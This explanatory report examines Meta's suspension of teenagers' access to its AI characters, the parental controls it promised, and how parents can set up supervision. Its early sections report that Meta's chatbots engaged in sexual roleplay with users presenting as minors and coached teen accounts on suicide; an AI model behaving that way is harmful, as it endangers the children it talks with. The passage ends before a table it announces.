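# Meta's parental controls and topic limits for teenagers' AI characters

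## Meta's AI characters and why teenagers lost access to them

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, runs chatbots on its apps called AI characters, each with a name and a personality. In October 2025, after months of criticism over romantic and sexual conversations between its chatbots and minors, Meta promised parents new controls over the characters their teenagers chat with. On 23 January 2026, before it had finished those controls, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide and include the controls in a new version.

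### Characters, the assistant and accounts for teenagers

An AI character plays a part, such as a cooking coach or a comedian's double. Meta AI is the company's general-purpose assistant, a single chatbot that answers questions and helps with learning under Meta's own name. The suspension applied only to characters, so teenagers could still use Meta AI.

Meta made its early characters itself. *Facebook's Generative Facelift* described chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that had celebrities' faces, including a "Dungeon Master" who looked like the rapper Snoop Dogg. In July 2024, the company opened AI Studio, its tool for making and finding characters, in the United States. Meta (2024) said anyone could build a character on the web or inside Instagram, from a template or from scratch, by choosing a name, personality, tone, avatar and tagline. The maker could keep the character private,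 share it with friends and followers, or let anybody find and chat with it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Performers and others with large followings could also set up an AI version of themselves to answer routine messages from fans.

The examples Meta chose for the launch were mild, such as a dog that gives affirmations and an adviser on camera lenses. But users could make their own characters, and by the summer of 2025 the ones teenagers could use included "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", which The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) gave as examples of the problem. On 10 August 2026, Meta stopped letting anyone create or edit characters in AI Studio, though existing ones still run.

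A Teen Account is an account for a user aged 13 to 17 on which Meta switches protective settings on by default. On Instagram, a teenager needs a parent's permission to change them. Supervision is an optional link between a parent's account and a teenager's, and parental controls work only through that link. Without supervision, a teenager still gets the default protections, but parents can't see or change anything about the chatbots. Before the suspension, a supervising parent could already see whether a teenager was chatting with characters and could cap total time on the app at as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta has since extended supervision. In *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, Hutchinson (2026) described its arrival that October in the assistant's own app, where parents can see the topics a child has asked about but not the conversations.

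### From the Content Risk Standards to a promise

The problem became public in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in explicit sexual roleplay with users who presented themselves as minors. A Meta spokesperson denied that the company had overlooked protections for children and teenagers.

In August Reuters published the rules behind the behaviour, after its reporters reviewed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Their report, which ran on Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, described the document as a manual for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta AI and the company's other chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but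 not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

The standards set the limits of what Meta would tolerate. According to the document, they did not necessarily reflect "ideal or even preferable" output, and they can't show how often a chatbot flirted with a child. The Journal's tests are better evidence that such flirting happened at all.

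Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said already prohibited content that sexualises children. He conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent, and the company declined to release the revised text. That account is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved the standards, and with what another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, acknowledged two weeks later. Zeff (2025) reported in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users* that, according to Otway, the chatbots could until then talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and potentially inappropriate romance in ways the company had considered appropriate.

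On 29 August, Otway announced two changes that Meta called interim. Meta would train its chatbots to avoid those four subjects with teenagers and point them to expert help, and it would limit teenagers, in her words, to "a select group of AI characters for now". The Decoder described the remaining characters as focused on education and creativity. Meta was responding to concerns about more than romance. MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* also pointed to a Washington Post report that Meta's chatbot had coached teenagers' accounts on suicide.

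By then politicians had taken up the matter. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, dated 15 August, US Senator Hawley (2025) ordered the company to preserve its records and hand over documents. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, dated 8 September, Senator Markey again urged it to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. The Federal Trade Commission and the attorney general of Texas opened inquiries.

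Meta chose a much more limited course than Markey's. On 14 October it announced that Teen Accounts on Instagram, and its AI chats with teenagers, would follow a content standard inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. Three days later Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, set out the parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents would be able to shut off or block characters and see what subjects came up, starting on Instagram "early next year". Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, pointed out that parents would not be able to turn off Meta AI. Ortutay also quoted Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, who thought the 14 October standard was meant to reassure parents and head off legislation Meta did not want.

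In the October post, Mosseri and Wang listed existing protections, including a rule that teenagers could only reach a limited group of characters focused on subjects like education, sports and hobbies. So by Meta's own account, the characters it withdrew three months later were ones it had already narrowed to suit teenagers.

### The pause

On Friday 23 January 2026, Meta updated the October post to announce that teenagers would lose access to the characters worldwide "starting in the coming weeks". The suspension, which Meta called a pause, applied to anyone who had given Meta a teenager's birthday. It also applied to anyone who claimed to be an adult but whom Meta suspected of being a teenager based on its age prediction technology, software that estimates age from an account's data.

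Meta wrote that the pause applied "across our apps". YPulse's *Meta is suspending teen's access to AI characters* (2026) listed Instagram, Facebook and Messenger but not WhatsApp, where Meta had also offered characters. Parents checking whether the pause took effect may want to check WhatsApp too.

Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge that the company removed teenagers' access because it did not want to build the parental controls twice, once for the current characters and again for their replacements. Ammon News reposted the article as *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*. Mosseri and Wang wrote that Meta had begun building a new version of the characters since October and that the promised controls would apply to that version. TechCrunch reported that Meta also cited parents' requests for more insight and control.

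Accounts of the new version differed. Vogel described a new iteration for both adults and teenagers. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) summarised TechCrunch's report as saying that Meta wanted a special version for teenagers, limited to education, sport and hobbies. Both accounts can be true if Meta builds one new system and restricts it for younger users, though the two versions would look different to outsiders. Meta gave no date for either.

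Vogel's explanation accounts for why Meta did not write controls for software it was about to replace, but not for why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime. They could have kept using the restricted characters that Meta had described as suitable in October. A plausible reason is that Meta had promised controls for early 2026 and would have visibly missed that date if it had left the characters open without them. Removing teenagers' access meant there was nothing for parents to switch off. Meta did not give this as a reason.

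Many reporters instead pointed to the timing, as Meta was about to face two trials over harm to children. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta's design choices exposed children to predators and that its feeds were addictive. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury trial began on 2 February, ten days after the announcement. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted in its report on the pause that Meta was due in court in Los Angeles the week after the announcement, alongside TikTok and YouTube. Lawyers in New Mexico gave their opening statements on 9 February, and Bloomberg's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) gives the same date for the start of the California trial. Both juries later found against Meta.

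YPulse wrote that the timing "isn't coincidental". Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters*, more cautiously noted that Meta had disclosed the move "quietly" and days before the New Mexico trial. *Meta's AI characters for teens taken down for upgrades* (2026) called it a Friday news dump, a release of awkward news when few journalists are looking. Futurism's *White Flag* correctly stressed that the promised tools had not arrived, but Meta had said "early next year" and it was only the third week of January.

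All of this is inference, but the court record gives it some support, because chatbots had become part of the New Mexico case while Meta was making its promises. On 10 October 2025, a week before announcing the parental controls, Meta told the court that producing its chatbot records was "entirely infeasible" so close to trial. It lost that argument at a hearing on 7 November, as Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported. In the week of the pause, Meta's lawyers were trying to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the trial, according to a Wired report cited in Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). An expert on child exploitation nevertheless testified to the judge in May, in the second phase of the case, about sexualised use of the chatbots by adults and adolescents. Meta therefore had a strong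 reason to want teenagers' access to the characters ended by February. Only Meta's own records could show whether that reason influenced the decision, and Meta still gives the new version as its explanation.

### What employees wrote about an off switch

On Monday 26 January, three days after the announcement, internal Meta messages from the New Mexico case became public. Torrez's office had obtained them through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. Several concern whether parents should be able to turn the chatbots off, the central issue in the October promise.

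In March 2024, four months before AI Studio opened, one Meta employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off". Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes the employee as saying that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision", a reference to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Reuters, in a report carried by Aaj News as *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), added that in the same exchange the employees discussed work on romance chatbots that Meta would allow for users under 18.

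Other messages show disagreement inside the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters that posed as minors, and Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed" and a public case based on choice and "non-censorship". But according to a message from the same month, he favoured blocking explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stopping adults from using underage characters for romance. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, feared that sexual interaction would become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products "to be known for" that.

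The March message is hearsay, because the employee who wrote it was repeating what the AI group's leaders had said Zuckerberg decided. Reuters noted that nothing the state cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg himself. But the employee was writing to a colleague nearly two years before the filing and had no obvious reason to invent a refusal.

Responding for Meta, Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and argued that even the selected ones showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. That is a fair reading of the February message, but it does not address the March one. In a separate statement to Engadget, Meta said that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs, and that the pause reinforced its commitment to delivering parental controls. In the statements as the two outlets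 printed them, Meta did not deny that its leadership turned down an off switch in 2024.

Those employees may also have wanted a broader switch than the one Meta later promised. They wrote of turning "GenAI" off, which seems to cover the assistant as well as the characters. The October 2025 control covered only the characters.

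## What Meta promised, and what it has delivered

In October 2025 Meta promised parents three new controls: turning off AI characters, blocking individual characters, and seeing the topics their teenagers raise with Meta AI and with characters. By December 2026 it had delivered only part of the third. Parents can see topics raised with Meta AI, but not those raised with characters. Meta has not released the other two controls, and teenagers still have no access to the characters they would apply to.

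### The October post, clause by clause

Mosseri and Wang introduced the new controls as "the updates we plan to make". The first would let parents turn off all of a teenager's one-on-one chats with characters. The second would let them block specific characters instead. The third would show parents the topics their teenagers discussed with characters and with Meta AI.

Under a separate heading, the post described what Meta already had in place. Teenagers could reach only a limited group of characters, focused on subjects like education, sports and hobbies. Parents could see whether their teenagers were chatting with characters, and could limit time on the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta also had a rule against age-inappropriate talk about self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. That week it had begun introducing the content standard inspired by film ratings, in English in the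 US, UK, Canada and Australia.

Judging whether Meta kept its promise requires keeping the two lists separate. Parents already had time limits in 2025, so these can't count as something Meta delivered in 2026, and combining the lists would give a misleading total of six new controls.

Meta also did not promise that parents could read the chats. A week after the announcement, Magid (2025), in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, described the insights as "general themes rather than transcripts". Magid runs ConnectSafely, a nonprofit that advises Meta and has taken money from it, but Meta's later help page matches his description. Meta delivered a list of topics, which is the kind of report it had described.

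The 15-minute limit is also confusing. Mosseri and Wang wrote that it applied to app use "overall" and that time spent talking to AIs counted towards it. A parent who uses it to hold chatbots to 15 minutes therefore has to hold all of Instagram to 15 minutes.

Some reports also suggested that the controls had already launched. MediaPost's *Instagram Will Allow Parents To Block AI Chatbots For Teens* began by saying that Instagram "is now providing" parents with more control, then quoted a video in which Mosseri said the controls would start the following year. Engadget corrected its January report on the pause to make clear that the planned controls had not rolled out. Meta's own wording probably added to the confusion, because the summary at the top of its October post uses "we're introducing" where the body uses "we plan to make".

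Meta said parents would "start to see these changes" early in 2026, beginning with Instagram, and planned to go first to English-language users in the same four countries. Strictly speaking, Meta committed only to starting then and set no date for any particular control. But the post listed the off switch first and mentioned it in the summary, so a parent reading it in October had good reason to expect the switch within a few months.

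In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the US film ratings, Meta added a note to the post saying that the association had not rated or approved anything on Instagram. The edit doesn't seem to have changed the promise to parents, since Magid had listed the same three controls in October 2025.

### What the January update changed

When Meta announced the pause, it wrote that the parental controls "will apply to the latest version of AI characters", which did not exist yet. The October post had promised the controls for "early next year", but that date no longer applied to characters, and Meta did not give a new one.

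The update also split the third control in two. Meta said it was still working on insights into teenagers' conversations with the assistant, which teenagers could keep using during the pause. Meta could therefore release those insights without waiting for the new characters.

In the update, Meta said the pause would last "until the updated experience is ready". It did not say explicitly that the off switch and the blocking tool would be ready by then. A spokesperson was firmer, telling Engadget that the updates would include parental controls, and the company told TechCrunch much the same. Sophie Vogel's explanation, that Meta did not want to build the controls twice, also implies that the new characters will come with them. If the characters return without an off switch, Meta will have gone back on what its spokespeople told reporters, though it might still defend the wording of its post.

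The topic limits are less well documented. Meta's January text contains nothing about which subjects the new characters may discuss. The commitment to education, sport and hobbies comes from what Meta told TechCrunch, which Diallo and Oreskovic both relayed. Meta probably meant it, since it matches the limit on the old characters, but a parent who wants to hold the company to it would have to rely on press reports.

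In April, The American Bazaar (2026) wrote that the plans for blocking characters or turning them off "have since shifted". That is fair if "shifted" means postponed, because Meta has not withdrawn either control.

### What has arrived

Meta released topic insights in April 2026 for parents supervising Teen Accounts in the US, UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil, announcing them in *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*. The release came slightly later than the "early" 2026 Meta had promised, but it covered one more country than originally planned and included Facebook and Messenger as well as Instagram from the start.

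Other countries were to follow "in the coming weeks", but the controls took more than five months to reach Japan. CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026), a report on a Japanese technology site, dates their arrival to 5 October. On the same day Meta extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose the Limited Content setting. Hutchinson reported that this setting further restricts the conversations a teenager can have.

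In its April announcement, Meta described its October promise as one to provide insights into conversations with "Meta's AI assistant". It left out the characters, which the October post had named first. Someone who read the April announcement first would conclude that Meta had fully delivered on its promise.

Meta has also added alerts for parents, which were not on the October list. In July, ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported plans for alerts about conversations with Meta AI. Bell (2026), in *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*, covered these notifications again in late October, along with alerts about searches on Facebook. In an emergency, such an alert could be more useful to a parent than a weekly list of topics, but it doesn't replace a control over characters and should be counted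 separately when checking what Meta promised.

The table takes the promises one at a time, with topic insights split by product because Meta delivered them for only one.

| Promise, in Meta's words | New or existing in October 2025 | Date delivered | Product covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "turn off their teen's access to one-on-one chats with AI characters entirely" | New | Not delivered | AI characters | Promised for the new version, no date |
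| "block specific AI characters" | New | Not delivered | AI characters | Promised for the new version, no date |
| "insights into the topics" discussed with characters | New | Not delivered | AI characters | No chats to report during the pause |
| "insights into the topics" discussed with Meta AI | New | April 2026 in five countries; Japan in October 2026 | Meta AI on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger; the Meta AI app since October 2026 | Available to supervising parents |
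| "a limited group of AI characters", on education, sports and hobbies | Existing | Before the October post | AI characters | Idle during the pause; Meta told TechCrunch the new version would have similar limits |
| "see if their teens are chatting with AI characters" | Existing | Before the October post | AI characters | Nothing to see during the pause |
| Time limits of "as little as 15 minutes per day overall" | Existing | Before the October post | The whole app, including its chatbots | Time limits available to supervising parents |
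| A "new version of AI characters" (January 2026) | Not in the October post | Not delivered | AI characters | No relaunch for teenagers announced |

Meta's pause on teenagers' access to AI characters makes its undelivered promises less urgent than they look. An off switch would block a teenager's access to the characters, and Meta has already done that for every teenager it can identify. But Meta can end the pause whenever it likes, and parents have no setting that would keep the characters off afterwards.

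### Whether the characters have come back

As of early December 2026, Meta has not announced a relaunch of AI characters for teenagers. Its clearest statement is on a help page about topic insights, which it updated in early May and which was still up in late June. Meta says there that teenagers can chat only with Meta AI, not with AI characters, and that it has removed the entry points to AI Studio and new chats with AIs for users under 18.

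Later events suggest the same. The October update to supervision concerned the assistant, and CoRRiENTE's detailed account of it includes no control over characters. In August, Meta closed AI Studio to new characters. It may have been preparing for the replacement, or it may be losing interest in characters altogether, and its announcements don't make clear which.

404 Media reported in spring 2025 that Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, but teenagers could still use characters such as "Step Mom" that summer, so blocking the tool evidently did not put all the characters out of reach. The 2026 help page goes further and rules out chatting with characters at all, but the mention of "new chats" leaves some doubt about whether teenagers can continue conversations that began before the pause. A parent can check by opening an old conversation with a character on the teenager's account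 and sending a message.

Meta recently launched Waddle World, a separate app that could be mistaken for the relaunch but has no stated connection to the new characters. *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as a game in which users raise a virtual pet that remembers what they tell it and creates content around their interests. In late October it was available only in the Philippines.

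It does show a weakness in how Meta worded its promise. A pet that gets to know a child has much in common with a chatbot that has a name and a personality. But the off switch would cover "AI characters", and Meta decides which of its products to call that. If it releases more companions as separate apps, parents will need to ask whether the controls cover them too.

### The off switch and the block list as designs

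Neither control exists, so we can judge them only from the description in the October post. The off switch is much stronger than the other control. It takes one decision, and because it would turn off one-on-one chats "entirely", it should also cover characters that Meta adds later. But it applies only to one-on-one chats, and Mosseri and Wang did not explain what would happen if a teenager met a character somewhere else, such as in a group conversation.

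The main problem is that teenagers would have access to the characters by default. Parents could "choose to turn off" the chats, but they would first need to set up supervision and find the switch. The teenagers whose parents didn't do this may include some who get the least adult attention, for whom a companion chatbot could matter most.

During the pause the default is the opposite, with access off for everyone Meta believes to be a teenager. If Meta relaunches the characters on the October design, families who want access to stay off will have to turn it off themselves, and many won't hear about the relaunch in time to do so.

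Meta could instead leave the characters off until a parent turns them on. It already requires a parent's permission for looser Teen Account settings on Instagram. Mosseri and Wang wrote that parents "already have a lot on their plates" and that Meta wanted to make things simpler for them. That is an argument for a default that protects teenagers whose parents are busy.

If Meta restricts the characters to school, sports and hobbies, leaving access on by default should do little harm when parents don't act, and teenagers without an engaged parent could still get help with a subject they find hard. Magid warned against a "one-size-fits-all approach" and thought parents should decide according to their own child, which they could do under either default. The better default depends mostly on how reliable the topic limits are. Meta was still retraining its chatbots to avoid romance with teenagers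 in August 2025, and its record before the pause doesn't justify much confidence.

A more basic problem with blocking characters one at a time is that the work grows with the number of characters. Suppose a parent would object to one character in ten. With 30 characters, the parent has to check all 30 to find the three to block. With 3,000, the parent has to check all 3,000 to find 300, and any new character is available until somebody notices it. A parent may not learn much from a name and a tagline about how a user-made character behaves. A teenager who loses one character could move to another that is nearly the same.

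How bad this would be depends on how many characters there are. In October 2025 teenagers had access only to what Mosseri and Wang called a limited group, and they gave no number. If it was a few dozen, a patient parent could manage. Meta hasn't said whether teenagers will have access to user-made characters in the new version, which would make the list much longer. A list of approved characters would avoid the problem, because the parent would pick a few and all others, including any added later, would stay blocked.

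A parent also has to know which characters the teenager uses. The insights Meta promised were about topics, and a topic such as "Entertainment" or "Relationships" doesn't identify the chatbot. In 2025, Character.AI, whose main product is chatbots with personalities, already gave parents weekly summaries that included the characters a teenager interacted with most, but not transcripts, according to Magid. Meta does let supervising parents see whom a teenager has chatted with over the past seven days. If that list names individual characters when the characters return, blocking them would be much more practical.

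### Why Meta AI stays on

Neither control would remove Meta AI. As part of the promise, Mosseri and Wang said the assistant would remain after a parent turned the characters off, "to offer helpful information and educational opportunities", with protections suited to the teenager's age. Elsewhere in the post they mentioned learning to code, graphic design and help with difficult school subjects. Meta gave the same reason in January for keeping the assistant available during the pause.

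These are decent reasons for offering teenagers an assistant, but they don't explain why parents who disagree shouldn't be able to turn it off, and the October post gives no separate argument for that. A parent might reasonably prefer a 13-year-old to get homework help somewhere other than Instagram.

Meta's own materials also show that it expects teenagers to ask the assistant about more than homework. It sorts their questions into subjects that include emotional health, relationship struggles, self-identity and romantic writing. The list doesn't show how often teenagers raise each subject, but Meta had enough reason to expect conversations about suicide that it built alerts for them. The internal standards that once permitted romantic conversations with children applied to Meta AI as well as to the other chatbots. A general-purpose assistant can often play a character when asked, so turning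 off the AI characters would not necessarily end the kind of conversation that worried the parent.

Meta does restrict the assistant directly. According to the help page, Meta AI will not engage with teenagers on suicide or eating disorders, or in romantic or sexual conversations, and points them to help where appropriate. If those restrictions hold, an off switch matters less. But Meta has not introduced them everywhere at the same pace. CoRRiENTE reported in October 2026 that the design inspired by film ratings was still to come in Japan, a year after Meta began introducing it in English.

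For now, a parent can make the assistant stricter in the Meta AI app by choosing Limited Content, or reduce its use on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger by limiting time on the whole app. OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT, as Magid described them in October 2025, let a parent set hours when a teenager can't use the assistant. The nearest equivalent on Instagram is a scheduled break, which also cuts the teenager off from friends on the app.

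## Setting up supervision and reading what it reports

Supervision starts only when both the parent and the teenager agree. A supervising parent can see which subjects the teenager raises with the assistant, limit time on most of Meta's apps and make the assistant's answers stricter. In some countries, Meta also alerts the parent when a chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The controls differ from app to app, and a parent who sets up supervision on only one app will miss what the teenager asks in the others.

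### Linking the accounts

Usually the parent starts by sending an invitation. The steps, based on Meta's *Set up supervision*, are:

1. Open Family Center, on the web or inside any of the apps, and tap "Get started".
2. Select the teenager's profiles, or share a link if a profile doesn't come up.
3. Tap "Send invite".
4. Ask the teenager to open the link and accept.

The invitation link expires seven days after the parent creates it, and a parent can have only one active link at a time. A parent with two teenagers will find it easiest to wait for the first to accept before inviting the second. A teenager can also start the process by sending a request to a parent.

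The teenager must be 13 to 17, or 14 to 17 in some regions, and the parent must be over 18. Only one parent can supervise a teenager, so parents who live apart have to decide which of them gets the reports and alerts. According to Meta's *Support your teen with supervision*, one parent can supervise up to five accounts. Supervision doesn't work if either person has blocked the other, and a later block ends it automatically.

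If a parent declines a request from a teenager under 16, Meta won't let the teenager change their safety settings until they turn 16. That keeps the default protections in place, which may suit some parents, but the parent gets no reports.

A parent or teenager can end supervision at any time. According to Meta's *Remove supervision*, a teenager can leave without a parent's approval, and Meta notifies the parent. iGeeksBlog's *Instagram Parental Controls* wrongly says the parent must approve. After leaving, the teenager has 24 hours to undo the decision and can't link to another parent during that time. An older Instagram help page says all supervision settings stay on the account for those 24 hours unless the parent removes them sooner. If that still holds, a teenager who leaves to get around a time limit will usually have to wait a day.

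A parent therefore can't impose supervision on a teenager who doesn't want it. If the settings are very strict, the teenager may leave supervision, and the parent would then lose the topic reports and alerts as well as the settings. It may be better to agree on moderate settings that the teenager will keep.

### Which controls work in which app

Since May 2026, a parent has been able to set up supervision on several apps with one invitation. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) announced this for Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta Horizon, the company's virtual reality platform. The controls for all four are in Family Center. Meta has since added Threads, its text-based social network.

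The separate Meta AI app followed in October, and MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) described that extension as global. Families who linked their accounts before then should check that Meta AI is among the profiles they supervise. It's also worth checking after a new invitation, because Meta's help page lists Meta AI among the apps covered by the single invitation, but its Family Center page does not.

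The table is based on Meta's published feature list for each app and on its announcements. "Not listed" means that Meta doesn't mention the control for that app.

| App | Topic insights | Daily time limit | Scheduled breaks or sleep mode | Stricter setting for Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes | Yes, across all devices | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 |
| Facebook | Announced in April 2026, but missing from later lists | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
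| Messenger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Threads | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Meta AI app and website | Yes, since October 2026 | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, since October 2026 |
| WhatsApp | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Meta's pages are inconsistent about whether parents can see topic insights on Facebook. In its April announcement, Meta wrote that parents using supervision on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram would see a new Insights tab. But *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, Meta's help page for the feature, mentions only Instagram and Messenger. The October list of features also omits topic insights from its Facebook section. Meta may have dropped the feature from Facebook, or may not have updated its help pages.

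A family can test whether the insights include Facebook chats. The teenager opens Meta AI inside Facebook and asks a detailed question about a subject they never normally raise, such as how a motorcycle gearbox works. Meta files motorcycles under "Vehicles". If that label doesn't appear in the Facebook insights within a day or so, the parent should assume that Facebook chats aren't being reported.

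WhatsApp is a bigger gap, because Meta offers its assistant there too but doesn't include WhatsApp among the apps that supervision covers. A parent may see an empty list in Family Center while the teenager talks to Meta AI on WhatsApp every day. Supervision does cover conversations with Meta AI on the company's AI glasses, though not music, calls or photos.

On Messenger, supervising parents can see the contacts a teenager has added, including "AIs they've chatted with". During the pause, a character on that list would be a reason to ask the teenager about it, although the entry could be left over from an old chat.

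### Setting a daily limit and breaks

To limit time on Instagram, a parent opens the teenager's account in Family Center and taps "Time management". The daily limit there caps total use, and sleep mode applies during chosen hours on chosen days. According to iGeeksBlog, sleep mode runs from 22:00 to 7:00 every day unless the parent changes it.

For both controls on Instagram, the parent also chooses whether the app reminds the teenager to close it or blocks them from using it when time is up. The teenager can ignore a reminder, so a parent who wants a firm limit needs to choose the block. Meta describes the same choice for daily limits on Facebook and Threads. For Messenger, it lists daily limits and scheduled breaks without mentioning the choice.

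The 15-minute minimum that Mosseri and Wang described covers the whole app. If a teenager with a 15-minute limit on Instagram watches videos for 12 minutes, 3 minutes remain for Meta AI. If they skip the videos, they can talk to Meta AI for the full 15 minutes.

Teenagers can get around the time limit by switching apps, because Meta lists a separate limit for each one. If a parent sets 15 minutes on each of Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, the teenager has 45 minutes a day and could spend all of it on Meta AI, which is available in all three. To hold the total to 15 minutes, the parent would have to allow 5 minutes per app, which is below the minimum. Switching devices doesn't give the teenager more time, because Instagram adds up the time from all of them.

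Meta lists no time limit for the Meta AI app, so a teenager who has used up the time on Instagram can open the Meta AI app and continue there. Parents who want to limit that app, or WhatsApp, will need the phone's built-in parental controls, which can also limit time on the other apps and don't require Meta's supervision.

In May, Meta promised to show parents a teenager's total time across its apps "in the coming months", but it did not promise a limit on that total. The total would at least let a parent notice the 45 minutes.

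The reported time may also be higher than the daily limit a parent set. Instagram says that time spent in the settings or the Help Center counts towards the total but not towards the limit.

### Choosing 13+ or Limited Content

The 13+ setting is the default on every Teen Account and follows Meta's October 2025 standard, which was inspired by film ratings. Meta trains the assistant to refuse sexual or romantic conversations, as well as requests such as recipes for alcoholic drinks. In *Setting the scene*, an article Meta paid her to write, Rodgers (2025) explained that a parent can give permission to loosen the setting only if supervision is switched on.

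Limited Content is the stricter choice. It began as a setting for what teenagers see on Instagram, and in July 2026 Meta extended it to conversations with Meta AI. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026) said that under this setting the assistant would decline "a broader range of prompts". It gave no example of a question the assistant would answer under 13+ but refuse under Limited Content, so parents can't tell in advance what they're choosing. They can find out by asking the assistant the same few questions under each setting, together with the teenager, and comparing the answers.

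On Instagram, Limited Content affects much more than the chatbot. Rodgers wrote that it filters more posts, restricts search results and stops teenagers from seeing, leaving or receiving comments under posts. A parent who only wants a stricter assistant would also be taking away comments, which many teenagers would mind much more. The Meta AI app has no posts or comments, so teenagers lose much less when a parent chooses Limited Content there.

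That makes the Meta AI app a sensible place to start for parents mainly worried about chatbots. But Meta describes the Instagram and Meta AI app settings separately and lists none for Messenger, so the stricter setting in the Meta AI app may not apply in the other two. Parents should test the assistant in each app their teenager uses.

When a parent chooses the stricter setting for Meta AI, Meta notifies the teenager, who then needs the parent's approval to change it back. The safety settings in Family Center also include an option called "Let your teen change these without you". Parents who want a setting to last can check that this option doesn't cover it.

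### Reading topic insights

To find topic insights, a parent opens Family Center, goes to the teenager's dashboard, looks for "Their AI interactions" and taps "Topic insights". The parent sees a list of up to ten broad topics that the teenager asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. The list doesn't include the teenager's messages, which Meta calls prompts, or the assistant's replies. The teenager can see the same topics.

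Meta sorts prompts into 16 topics: Academics, AI, Business and Shopping, School, Entertainment, Health and Well-being, Lifestyle, Places, Current Events, People, Relationships, Spirituality, Technology, Travel, Vehicles and Writing. The list shows at most ten of them for a given week, and Meta doesn't explain how it chooses which ones. Most teenagers probably won't reach that limit, but a heavy user could.

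Meta gives examples of how it sorts prompts. If a teenager asks how photosynthesis works for plants near the forest floor, the parent sees "Academics". A request for the plot of the second *Dune* film appears as "Entertainment", and a question about an easy snack after school appears as "Lifestyle". If a teenager asks how to help a friend feel better when his siblings often ignore him, the parent sees "Relationships".

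Because the insights cover only the past seven days, a parent who checks every two weeks misses the first week, and Meta doesn't mention any way to look further back. Checking on the same day each week avoids this. In April, Meta also said the insights cover the "specific app" in which the parent is looking, so a parent would need to check the list for each app the teenager uses.

Topics appear even when Meta AI refuses to answer. If a teenager asks for a cocktail recipe and the assistant declines, the parent will probably still see "Lifestyle", which includes food and drink. This is useful because what a teenager asks can matter as much as the answer. But parents can't use the list to judge whether the assistant's restrictions are working, since refused and answered questions look the same.

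No topics appear if the teenager hasn't used Meta AI. A parent may see "No topics available yet" if the teenager has used it but the prompts were too short or lacked context. Meta gives a casual greeting as an example of a prompt that is too short.

The second message matters because people who use a chatbot for company often write the way they text a friend, in short prompts such as "hey", "bad day" or "idk". Questions about homework tend to be longer and easier to classify, so the list may cover schoolwork better than the kind of personal conversation that led parents to ask for these controls. Meta hasn't published figures on how many prompts it leaves unclassified, so it's hard to know how large the problem is.

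### What a topic label can hide

The labels are so broad that a single one can cover both harmless and worrying messages. "Relationships" is the clearest case, since it includes couples, families, friendships, parenting, relationship struggles, self-identity, community relationships and "interactions with AI". A parent who sees it can't tell whether the teenager asked how to comfort a friend or told Meta AI that it was the only one who understood them.

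The questions about snacks, siblings and websites in the table below come from Meta. The others are illustrations, matched to labels using Meta's list of what each topic includes.

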